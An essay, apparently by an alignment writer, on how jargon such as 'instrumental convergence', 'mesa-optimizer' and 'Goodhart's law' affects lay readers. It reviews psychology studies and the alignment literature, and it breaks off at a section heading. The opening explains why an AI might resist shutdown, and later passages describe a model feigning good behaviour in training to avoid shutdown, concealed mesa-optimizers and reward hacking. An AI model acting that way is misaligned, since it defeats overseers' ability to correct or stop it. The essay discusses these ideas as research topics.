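The following is a prediction from Cruz and Lombrozo's results. Suppose that a lay reader asks why an advanced AI system might resist a shutdown. A circular answer could be:

> Because it would act to stay in operation.

With jargon added, this becomes:

> Because it would act to stay in operation (specifically, through instrumental convergence).

Staying in operation is a standard example of instrumental convergence, so the second answer names the general claim but gives no reason to accept it. A complete answer has to supply the reason:

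> Whatever goal the system has, it can't pursue that goal after a shutdown. If it can plan, it may work this out and try to keep running, even though nobody gave it that aim.

A specialist might put the complete answer like this, using "terminal goal" for something an agent wants for its own sake:

> Continued operation is a convergent instrumental goal because it serves almost any terminal goal. An agent that can plan may therefore adopt it.

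If the results carry over, adding "instrumental convergence" to the circular answer should make readers find it more satisfying, see fewer gaps in it and think its author more expert, but not find it easier to understand. Adding the term to the complete answer should barely change satisfaction and should lower comprehensibility. The specialist's version should do worse than the plain one on both. The plain complete answer should score higher than the circular answer with jargon, by about the 0.9 points that separated the two kinds in the candy, wine and candle studies.

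A follow-up question should then reduce the benefit of the term. For example, readers could be asked why a system whose only goal is to sort photographs would have a reason to keep running. Those who read the complete answer can reply that the system can't sort photographs after a shutdown. The circular answer gives readers no basis for a reply, whether or not it includes the term.

Readers who assumed that "instrumental convergence" stands for a proper argument would be right that one exists, unlike the readers who trusted "plotens". But they couldn't tell from the term whether the argument is good.

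The prediction could fail for several reasons. "Leptons" and "acidogenesis" sound like established science, but "instrumental convergence" consists of two words that many readers know. If they don't recognise it as a technical term, they have no reason to think it fills a gap. Cruz and Lombrozo also expect that better informed or more sceptical readers might question whether the jargon is legitimate. They chose topics that were new to most participants, but many people already have opinions about AI, and some distrust the people who warn about it.

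Another difference is that the experiments asked why something happens, which assumes that it does. Few participants probably had a firm view beforehand on whether crushed candy gives off light. Alignment writers also want to persuade people that an AI system would resist a shutdown, so a satisfying explanation of why it would may not be enough.

It is also unclear how much satisfaction matters outside a survey, because Cruz and Lombrozo measured what people said about explanations, not what they did with them. Mock trials provide some evidence that satisfaction can affect decisions. *The Message or the Messenger* reports experiments in which mock jurors who were more satisfied with an expert's explanation were more likely to reach the verdict that the testimony supported. When the researchers then made the explanation more satisfying without materially changing its content, jurors thought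 the expert more competent, which in turn predicted their verdicts. If a technical term can produce that kind of satisfaction, it might also sway someone deciding on AI policy.

Cruz and Lombrozo think jargon might also make up for other defects, such as weak evidence or an unspecified mechanism, but they haven't tested this. This effect would matter more for alignment writing than circularity does, because people who write about AI systems that don't exist yet can offer little direct evidence, and readers who take a technical term as a sign of such evidence would overestimate how much there is.

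## The health forum experiments: more competent, less honest, less caring

A reader can find an explanation satisfying and still distrust its writer. Zimmermann and Jucks, psychologists at the University of Münster, asked participants about the writer as well as the text. They measured trust in the writer with the scale by Hendriks and colleagues, which has separate scores for competence, integrity and benevolence.

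The 98 participants were mostly students, about half of them in psychology, and none had studied medicine or nutrition. Each read ten posts about nutrition myths, such as coffee and dementia or how many eggs are healthy. Five posts used Greek and Latin medical terms, and five used the everyday German equivalents. All participants were told that experts had written the posts. About half were told that the posts came from a forum where medical professionals talk to one another, and the rest that they came from one where professionals advise the public.

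The table shows the average ratings, reversed so that 7 is the best score (on the original scale it was 1).

| Judgment of the author | High jargon | Low jargon | Difference | Partial eta squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 5.18 | 4.81 | +0.37 | 0.28 |
| Integrity | 4.42 | 4.58 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Benevolence | 4.34 | 4.53 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Partial eta squared is a measure of effect size:

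$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{jargon}}}{SS_{\text{jargon}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

SS_jargon is the variation in ratings associated with the wording, and SS_error is the variation left unexplained. By a common rule of thumb, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 or more is a large one. But every participant rated both kinds of post, so the calculation leaves out stable differences between generous and harsh raters, which makes the wording's share of the variation look bigger. The gain in competence was less than half a standard deviation. Jargon users still scored above the midpoint of 4 for both honesty and caring, so readers did not think them dishonest or uncaring.

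The scale's overall score was nearly the same with jargon (4.70) as without it (4.66), because higher ratings for competence offset lower ratings for honesty and caring. If the researchers had asked only how trustworthy the author was, they would probably have concluded that jargon makes no difference.

Participants also thought that authors who used jargon had adapted much less to their audience, and said they understood these posts less well. Perhaps they rated these authors as less benevolent because they thought the authors could have helped them and didn't bother, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants could also compare the two kinds of post because everyone read both. Someone who reads a single post about mesa-optimizers, with no plain version to compare it to, might react less strongly.

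*Believing in Expertise* (Thon and Jucks, 2017), an earlier experiment from Münster, had 127 people judge health information from writers with or without medical credentials, who used technical or everyday language. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019) gives "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as examples of the two styles. Technical language again lowered the writers' perceived integrity, and it also made their information seem less credible. Medical credentials raised perceived expertise and credibility. Participants knew that the credentials had influenced them but didn't realize that the technical language had. An alignment writer who asks outsiders whether the jargon bothers them may therefore get a misleading answer.

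The two experiments had different results on whether jargon affected the credibility of the information. The nutrition experiment found no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, credibility averaged 2.97 with jargon and 2.99 without.

Not every difficult word makes a writer seem more competent. *From complexity to clarity* (2024) cites research in which people thought scientists were more intelligent when their work used simple words, such as "job" rather than "occupation". "Occupation" is more formal, but people learn it without special training, so using it doesn't show that a writer has such training. Zimmermann and Jucks used specialist terms, as did Cruz and Lombrozo, who also found that jargon makes a source seem more expert.

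### Language that fits the forum

Zimmermann and Jucks mainly wanted to know whether a forum's intended audience changes how readers judge jargon. They drew on communication accommodation theory, which describes how speakers adjust their language towards or away from that of their listeners. They predicted that jargon would do better in the forum for professionals and plain wording in the forum for the public.

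Posts with jargon were rated more credible than plain posts in the professional forum (3.05 versus 2.97) and less credible in the public forum (2.90 versus 3.00). The paper reports this interaction as significant (F = 3.10, p = .04).

That p-value needs a second look. It is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the audience made no difference to the effect of jargon. For a comparison like this one, F is the square of the more familiar t statistic:

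$$t = \sqrt{3.10} \approx 1.76$$

With 95 degrees of freedom, a t of 1.76 gives p ≈ .04 in a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, and p ≈ .08 in a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in either direction. The paper states that all its tests were one-sided. That is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the result misses the conventional .05 threshold under the usual two-sided test.

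The audience effect is also small, at about a tenth of a point in each forum. The researchers had predicted the same pattern for the authors' trustworthiness and for how well the authors seemed to adapt to their audience, but found it for neither. The effect hints that information is more believable when its language fits the audience, but the evidence is too weak for a writer to rely on. The effects of jargon on competence, integrity and benevolence are much firmer, since all three p-values remain well below .05 in a two-sided test.

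Participants also rated experts as more benevolent in the professional forum (4.57) than in the public one (4.30), and this difference is significant in a two-sided test too. This is surprising because the experts in the public forum were there to help people like the participants. Participants may have been less likely to suspect a sales pitch when experts were talking to colleagues, but no one asked them about this.

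### Whether plain text makes readers too sure of themselves

Some psychologists worry that plain wording makes readers overconfident. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, describe an "easiness effect". In earlier experiments, people read arguments for medical claims, written either in technical terms or in familiar words. Those who read the plain version agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment more and felt less need to consult an expert. Plain words don't make the underlying science any simpler, so the extra confidence was unearned. The effect appeared even when the source was obviously not credible. Telling readers that a claim was controversial, or that the topic was very complex, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

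A plain article on AI risk might likewise convince readers that they can settle the question after ten minutes. Many readers will already have an opinion, though, and the 2021 experiment tested this case with 43 students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts. Two attributed climate change to human activity (methane emissions and forest clearing) and two to nature (solar cycles and changes in the earth's orbit). In each pair, one text was plain and the other technical. The ratings are on seven-point scales.

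| Outcome | Fits belief: plain | Fits belief: technical | Contradicts belief: plain | Contradicts belief: technical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |

Plain wording made a clear difference only when the text fitted what the students already believed. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect on the other texts, and for agreement, the difference in effect between the two kinds of text just missed significance (p = .066). If the pattern holds for AI, plain wording will make worried readers surer of their view. It will do little to win over sceptics, but it won't make them surer of theirs.

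The students also wrote to an imaginary friend to explain their judgments. After reading technical texts, more than a third said the text's difficulty was one reason. So some readers notice that the wording influences them, unlike the participants in the experiment on credentials.

Fick and colleagues ran a much larger conceptual replication, testing the earlier idea with new materials and methods on 1,192 participants. The easiness effect did not appear. Avoiding jargon did not make readers overrate their ability to judge the text, or make the author seem less expert. It did make the author seem more honest and better disposed towards others, in line with the nutrition experiment.

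Another experiment published in the same year did find the effect, so the dispute isn't over. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated video summaries of psychology studies, based either on the scientific abstract or on a plain-language summary. Students rated the plain-language videos as more credible (5.16 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale) and were more confident that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). Some had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video warning them about the easiness effect, but it made no detectable difference.

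The plain videos also had simpler pictures and ran slightly longer, so jargon was not the only thing that varied. Even with the plain videos, confidence stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Participants were not detectably readier to decide without further information, and they were just as interested in finding the full paper or another video on the topic. Together, the two recent experiments suggest that plain wording sometimes raises confidence but needn't stop people from looking further. Higher confidence is therefore a weak reason to keep jargon in a text for the public, especially when plain wording seems to improve readers' opinion of the author's motives. A writer who is still concerned can say that experts disagree about AI risk, which is true and may make readers more cautious.

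Enthusiasm is a poor substitute for jargon. König and Jucks had 270 students read a forum post about brain scanning, with or without phrases such as "simply groundbreaking". The enthusiastic author seemed more manipulative and less knowledgeable, and his information seemed less credible. Enthusiasm also lowered readers' ratings of his integrity and benevolence when he introduced himself as a scientist, but not when he introduced himself as a lobbyist.

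### When jargon is evidence of expertise

Readers who infer competence from jargon may be reasoning well. Suppose someone comes across an unknown author and thinks it equally likely that the author is an expert or an impostor. Suppose also, with invented figures, that 80% of experts and 20% of impostors use the field's technical terms. If the author uses them, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{expert} \mid \text{terms})}{P(\text{impostor} \mid \text{terms})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

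Odds of 4 to 1 mean the reader should now be 80% confident that the author is an expert. But if 70% of impostors learn to copy the terms, the second fraction becomes 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and confidence rises only from 50% to 53%.

By the same figures, if an author writes plainly, the reader's confidence that the author is an expert falls to 20% in the first case, because most experts would have used the terms, but only to 40% in the second. Jargon can even lower the reader's confidence. This happens if only 40% of experts use the terms when writing for the public, because the rest translate them, while 70% of impostors still use them. An author who uses the terms then has a 36% chance of being an expert.

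So the inference is reasonable when the terms are hard to pick up without training and experts have no reason to avoid them. A doctor's notes to another doctor meet both conditions. Alignment writing for the public meets neither very well, because anyone can learn the terms from open forums or get them from a chatbot, and experts who want to persuade outsiders have good reason to leave them out. Insiders can still tell whether a writer uses "mesa-optimizer" correctly, which is harder to fake, but lay readers can tell only that the writer used the word.

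Participants in the nutrition experiment could learn even less from jargon, because they already knew that every author was an expert. At most, they could infer how expert each author was. They still rated the jargon users as more competent.

### Two experts with the same vocabulary

Jargon is no help at all when the reader has to choose between two people who both use it. Imagine that one researcher argues that instrumental convergence makes advanced AI dangerous, and another, equally fluent in the vocabulary, argues that the reasoning fails. The reader may conclude that both are probably experts. But if the two would have used the same terms whichever of them was right, then

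$$\frac{P(\text{both use terms} \mid \text{first is right})}{P(\text{both use terms} \mid \text{second is right})} = 1$$

and the reader is no closer to knowing whom to believe.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes "esoteric" statements, whose truth a novice can't check, from "exoteric" ones, which a novice can. A statement may be esoteric because the novice lacks the evidence or because it uses technical vocabulary the novice doesn't know. A plain rewrite helps the novice understand what the statement claims but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

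Goldman thinks a novice can still find reasons to prefer one expert, including in how the experts debate. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other doesn't do the same, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more, even without being able to check the answers. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much poorer sign, because practice in debating can produce them without any knowledge of the subject. Jargon can also be learned without that knowledge. It can hide the better evidence too, since a reader who doesn't understand the terms may not be able to tell an answer from a change of subject.

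The novice can also ask what other experts think, but a head count may mislead. Suppose that X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. Y's agreement adds something to X's only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

A guru's devoted followers fail this condition because they would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right. A thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Ten forum members who all write about "mesa-optimizers" may have examined the argument separately, or they may have taken the word and the conclusion from the same post. As in any field, an outsider can't tell which happened from their shared vocabulary, and has to find out whether they criticise one another.

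Credentials and interests are often easier to check than arguments. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A lay reader who can't follow an argument about AI risk can still find out whether its author works for an AI company.

Goldman suggests that an expert's past success may be the best evidence of all. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. A novice can therefore credit an expert whose predictions keep coming true, without understanding how the expert made them. This works only if the novice understands what was predicted. A lay reader can check "The agent will head for the red objects when the doors are blue" by watching the agent,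 but won't understand "The mesa-objective will diverge under distributional shift" even after it has come true. Alignment writers who want credit from outsiders for their predictions therefore have a reason to state them plainly beforehand.

Another philosopher, Levy (2024), doubts in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that such criteria can solve the novice's problem. He accepts that they are useful guides, but argues that applying them in any depth takes real expertise. Judging whether a reply answers an objection, for instance, may require much of the knowledge the novice lacks. He would rather promote better-placed trust than ask novices to decide between experts. If he is right, readers' impressions of a writer's honesty and good will matter even more, since lay readers must trust someone whose arguments they can't assess.

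### Strangers on a specialists' forum

When specialists write for one another on LessWrong, the site resembles the professional forum in the nutrition experiment. Outsiders who find their posts are much like the participants, who were reading a conversation among doctors. If the audience result is real, jargon may make such a post slightly more believable to these outsiders, but slightly less believable when someone shares it as an introduction for the public.

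The comparison is loose, however. Zimmermann and Jucks kept their description of the forum on screen for at least 16 seconds and repeated a short version before every post. Someone who follows a link to LessWrong may not know who the intended readers are, and alignment writers disagree about whom they should address there. The participants also knew that the authors were experts. A stranger who sees only a username on LessWrong has more need of jargon as a clue to expertise, even though newcomers to the site can easily pick it up.

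Readers may not forgive jargon even when they know it is meant for professionals. Jargon lowered ratings of the writer's benevolence by 0.27 points in the public forum and by 0.10 in the professional one, but the difference between those figures could easily be chance. Participants rated the plain posts as better adapted to their audience even when the audience was doctors. The researchers suspect that participants were judging whether the posts suited anyone who might come across them, including themselves. Strangers reading LessWrong may do the same, and think less of a writer for using a word that the writer's colleagues wouldn't notice.

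Zimmermann and Jucks propose testing whether it helps if experts state whom they are addressing. An alignment writer could do this in one line at the top of a post. But their participants already knew who the intended audience was and still rated authors who used jargon lower on integrity and benevolence, so a link to a plain version would probably be more helpful to readers who aren't colleagues.

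## Mesa-optimizer and Goodhart: what the names tell a newcomer

Some alignment terms lose more meaning than others when a writer replaces them with plain language. "Mesa-optimizer" has a strict definition, but outsiders can learn almost nothing from the name. Many outsiders already know the name "Goodhart's law", but its meaning has broadened so much that specialists have split it into four variants. The researchers who coined or refined these terms did not test them on lay readers, so any account of what a newcomer would guess from them is conjecture.

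### A word built to mirror "meta"

Hubinger and colleagues coined "mesa-optimizer" to replace "optimization daemon", which they thought made software sound too much like a person. They modelled the word on "meta-optimizer", a system whose task is to produce or tune other optimizers. "Meta" is Greek for "above", and they used "mesa" to mean "below", placing a mesa-optimizer one layer beneath the ordinary training process. In modern Greek, though, *mesa* usually means "inside", so even a Greek speaker might not guess which layer they meant.

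Hubinger and colleagues first define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Machine learning always involves at least one optimizer, the training algorithm, which searches for network settings that perform well. They call this algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective.

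A trained network is usually not an optimizer itself. An image classifier, for instance, turns pictures into labels. But training might produce a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one. That network would be a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to pick would be its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective, which is whatever led to good performance during training. Inner alignment concerns the gap between it and the base objective, which programmers do specify.

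Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with evolution, though they admit the analogy is only evocative. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, which produced brains that make plans and pursue goals. People who decide not to have children may be doing well by their own goals but very badly by evolution's criterion.

Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on what happens inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. Two networks could therefore behave identically even though only one is a mesa-optimizer, and an observer who saw only their behaviour couldn't tell which.

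A newcomer can learn little of this from the name. "Optimizer" might suggest a program that speeds up a slow computer. Machine learning researchers could misread it differently, because in their field an optimizer is normally the training algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues warn in their paper against a third misreading, that a mesa-optimizer is a small agent somewhere inside the network, when the term refers to the network itself.

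The obvious substitutes have problems too. "Learned optimizer" could also describe the product of meta-optimization, which the paper treats as a separate subject. "Inner optimizer", a phrase from earlier discussions, could mislead readers into picturing a small agent inside the system. A journalist would probably write "an AI with a goal of its own", which doesn't mention search and implies that the system's goal differs from the developers' goal. The definition allows the two to match. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "robustly aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective in all conditions.

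A longer but better substitute is "a trained system that works out how to reach a goal, which may not be the goal its developers trained it on". Its main omission is the requirement that the system contain an explicit representation of its goal. Most lay readers won't miss this, but a sceptic might, because they would want to dispute whether trained networks contain such representations.

### The agent that ran past the coin

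Alignment researchers also have a newer term, "goal misgeneralization", for a failure that doesn't depend on what is inside the network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game in which it starts on the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

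The agent still played well, so it had not simply broken down in unfamiliar conditions. Langosco and colleagues call it "goal misgeneralization" when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. When they moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it.

Langosco and colleagues first called the failure "objective robustness failure". In a later version of the paper they switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah of DeepMind had proposed. They wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing, and to avoid having two names for one phenomenon. They say they chose not to call it a kind of mesa-optimization because they wanted to stress the link to existing research on how systems generalize, and didn't want the term to depend on a notion of optimization. These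 reasons all concern other researchers, and the paper doesn't argue that the new name is easier for the public.

The two terms have different meanings. To call the coin agent a mesa-optimizer, someone would have to show that its network searches for ways to achieve an objective, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate this. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a model only has to behave as if it were pursuing the wrong goal in a setting where it could have pursued the right one. It doesn't need an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one.

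In one of their examples, the researchers prompted a language model with ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" It behaved as though its task were to ask a question before answering. This counts as goal misgeneralization whether or not the model searched for anything.

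A mesa-optimizer needn't have the wrong goal either. It could search for ways to reach the right goal and choose a way that does harm. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts accurately by making its predictions come true.

Even the word "goal" is less precise here than it sounds. In one test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "get to the wall". Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions beside the wall. The "learned" goal is a researcher's best summary of what the agent does, and the system's reward estimates fit a different summary.

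### Experts who draw the line in different places

Specialists relate mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization in different ways, even though jargon is supposed to be precise enough to justify the effort of learning it. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, which fits only mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct phenomena that sometimes occur together. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents them as separate ways a system can end up with a bad goal and adds that a mesa-optimizer, unlike a system whose goal has misgeneralized, may conceal itself. But Shah and colleagues' examples of goal misgeneralization include an imagined model that behaves well in training because it knows that its developers might otherwise shut it down.

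"Inner alignment" has also changed meaning. Hubinger and colleagues applied the term only to mesa-optimizers. Three years later, Shah and colleagues used "inner misalignment" as another name for goal misgeneralization, which can occur without a mesa-optimizer. Someone who had learned the term from the first paper would misread the second.

Both names remain in use. *The Veto Variable* uses both, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts goal misgeneralization with "goal misspecification" and mentions "outer alignment" failure only as another name for misspecification. Two papers are too few to show which vocabulary is becoming more common, but they do show that an outsider who reads recent work will meet several overlapping sets of terms.

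Newcomers can probably guess more from "goal misgeneralization" than from "mesa-optimizer", since they know the word "goal" and can see that something has gone wrong with it. But in everyday speech a generalization is a sweeping statement, so they might imagine a goal that is too vague. They might also take "goal" to mean that the system wants something. Either misreading would make the term "sneaky" jargon, unlike "mesa-optimizer".

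"The AI learned the wrong goal" is a fair plain substitute, but it omits two parts of the definition, that the system stays competent and that the developers had rewarded the right thing. Both are easy to restore with the example of the agent that still plays the game skilfully but runs to the end of the level because that is where the coin always was.

### A central banker's joke

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. During the 1970s, central banks set targets for the money supply, and the statistical relationships behind those targets broke down, apparently most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Charles Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He called this Goodhart's law himself. In *goodharts law* (2018), a first-person account apparently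 written by Goodhart and reposted on a blog, the author recalls that he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line".

Most people know Goodhart's law in a different, more general form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) cites her article, which appeared in 1997 and dealt with audits of British universities. Writers often credit Goodhart instead. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026), a Spanish-language paper on education, attributes the sentence to his 1975 paper and treats the law as well known.

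Economists and people who work in education may recognise the name "Goodhart's law", which gives it an advantage over "mesa-optimizer". A teacher who has seen a school drill pupils for an exam can test the idea against experience. But that teacher may also assume the law only applies when people game a target, and miss the cases where nobody is gaming anything.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that people have stretched the term so far that its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. By their definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four kinds, following an earlier post by Garrabrant, and acknowledge that these don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. The basketball example in the table comes from Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*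 (2019), and the others from Manheim and Garrabrant.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Plain substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks whatever else raises the score | A team drafts basketball players on height alone | "The highest scorer often isn't the best" |
| Extremal | Picking extreme scores leads to conditions where the old relationship fails | A wind gauge reads too low above the speed it can handle | "The rule fails outside the range where we checked it" |
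| Causal | Someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't help the goal | A teacher changes pupils' grades, and they learn nothing more | "Changing the score doesn't change the thing it measures" |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred them | "People game the measure" |

The plain substitutes are at least as informative as the technical names, and together they tell a lay reader more than "Goodhart's law" does. However, they don't show that the four problems are related. A specialist who writes "this will Goodhart" is warning of all four at once, perhaps without knowing which to expect. That is convenient among colleagues, but when an outsider asks what exactly will go wrong, the specialist should say which of the four problems to expect.

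One insider's forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects to grouping the regressional kind under "Goodhart", because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, while this kind may be just the unavoidable error of using an imperfect measure.

### A score of 4 that is worth 2

The regressional kind is the easiest to work through. Eric Neyman sets up an example in *How much do you believe your results?*, in which a team runs randomized trials of two thousand interventions. Each intervention has a true quality V, and each trial adds a random error E:

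$$S = V + E$$

V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2. About five of the two thousand interventions should score 4 or more. The expected quality of one that scores exactly 4 is

$$E[V \mid S = 4] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(V, S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)} \times 4 = \frac{1}{2} \times 4 = 2$$

The symmetry of the example gives the same answer without the formula. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. An intervention that scores 4 is probably good, but luck probably also raised its score.

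The measure still works here, and nobody cheated. An intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so the team should still choose the higher score but halve it before promising results. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point when it suggests Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, as the apparent remedy for the regressional kind. A reader who knew only the popular sentence might conclude that the team should ignore the scores.

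The popular sentence also leaves out what determines whether harder selection helps. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forum post with a mathematical argument, shows that this depends heavily on how often very large errors occur. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a higher score always means higher expected quality. If errors are "heavy-tailed", very large ones are uncommon but less rare. When the errors have much heavier tails than the qualities, light selection raises expected quality, but extreme selection brings it back down to the average.

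Suppose, as a crude example, that a typing mistake adds 100 points to the score in one trial in ten thousand. Almost every intervention that scores above 50 then does so because of a typing mistake, and the average quality of those interventions is about 0. A team that only accepts scores above 50 does no better than one that picks at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a "weak" Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the measure does nothing for the true goal, from a "strong" one, under which it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. This makes "law" a misleading word for newcomers, who may take it to mean that every target must fail.

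*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes people asking an AI system for many research plans and keeping the one that human judges rate highest. If the judges make only modest mistakes, this should work well. If they occasionally mistake a worthless plan for a brilliant one, choosing the top-rated plan from a very large number may mainly select for those mistakes. The post notes that its model is simplified, since it treats rating errors as independent of a plan's quality. Still, a writer who says only that the plan will fail "because of Goodhart's law" leaves out the assumption about the judges' mistakes that a critic would most want to examine.

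Lay readers might accept that explanation anyway, if the name fills a gap as the jargon did in Cruz and Lombrozo's circular explanations. Suppose someone asks why a chatbot with excellent test scores disappoints its users. A fuller answer, along the lines of *Why machines will still not rule the world*, doesn't need Goodhart's name. The chatbot's training data may have included the test questions, so its score partly measures how well it learned the test.

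A researcher could separately test whether a name taken from a person puts readers off more than a descriptive one. Two groups would read the same explanation, with the effect called "Goodhart's law" in one version and "the target effect" in the other. Both groups would then predict what will happen in a new case, which would show whether the descriptive name helped them understand or only made the text feel easier.

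### Familiar words can misfire too

"Reward hacking" is the descriptive term closest to Goodhart's law in AI writing. It means that a system scores well on its reward function in a way that subverts its designers' intent. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) distinguishes reward hacking from Goodhart's law, which it also applies to how businesses use metrics. A newcomer can guess that reward hacking involves cheating for a prize, which is nearly right, but "hacking" may also suggest an intruder breaking into the system.

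The term "reward hacking" is also too narrow to replace "Goodhart's law". The lucky intervention with a score of 4 involves no hacking. The term doesn't fit the coin agent either, because the agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that exploits a badly chosen reward gets a high score for unwanted behaviour, while a system with a misgeneralized goal gets a low score on the reward it was trained on.

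In computer security, researchers did hear from readers about a name made of ordinary words, "Trusted Execution Environment." This is a protected area of a computer that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine. "Execution" here means running a program, which is not the first meaning most people would think of. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of the technology on 966 American adults in two surveys. Participants imagined joining a medical study or buying a smart home device that would protect their data this way. More than nine in ten had been unfamiliar with the technology.

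The word "trusted" backfired with some participants. One doubted that the data would be secure, "especially with the words 'trusted environment'". In the second survey, three people seemed suspicious of being told to trust the technology. One of them mocked the explanation as a sales pitch and added, "You like acronyms right man?" McCall and colleagues advise technologists not to tell people which technology they should trust.

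That advice rests on a handful of written comments. The researchers never varied the name, so they can't say whether another would have worked better. They did vary the opening sentence of the explanation, and the version that stressed trust had no significant effect on how safe people felt or how willing they were to take part. The comments show that a familiar word can make some readers suspicious, but not how many. "Alignment" might cause similar suspicion in readers who wonder whose intentions the system will be aligned with.

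Ohio State participants chose not to open the mouseover definitions, but some readers will look for more information when a writer offers it. In the second survey, 77% of the participants who could click to expand answers to common questions opened at least one. The answers helped people with some questions about what the technology does, but made them more likely to get some questions about its limits wrong. A glossary link may likewise leave readers of an alignment post better informed about a term but too confident about what it covers.

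McCall and colleagues have firmer evidence on wording. Explanations that named a specific threat, malicious software elsewhere on the computer, significantly improved answers about that threat in three of the four scenarios. In one medical scenario, they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.67 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 8.1). Non-technical wording also significantly improved answers to one question, about who could access the data.

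Participants were much worse at working out what wasn't stated in the text. In the first survey, 87.2% knew that the people running the study or developing the device could access the data, but only 57.2% recognised that those people could therefore steal it.

A plain substitute for an alignment term should probably spell out the consequence of the problem it describes. Readers who learn that an AI system "learned the wrong goal" may picture a confused, clumsy machine. The writer has to add that the system may pursue the wrong goal as skilfully as it would have pursued the right one.

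## Instrumental convergence and the reception of alignment writing by machine learning researchers

Many machine learning researchers are outsiders to alignment writing, even though they develop the kind of systems that alignment writers worry about and use a great deal of jargon themselves. Someone who can read a proof about neural networks may never have seen the term "instrumental convergence", although many warnings about advanced AI depend on the argument behind it. Surveys of these researchers provide some of the few available figures on how many outsiders know alignment terms. None of the surveys compared people who read the terms with people who read plain words, so they can't show how the vocabulary itself affects readers.

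### Two goals that call for the same means

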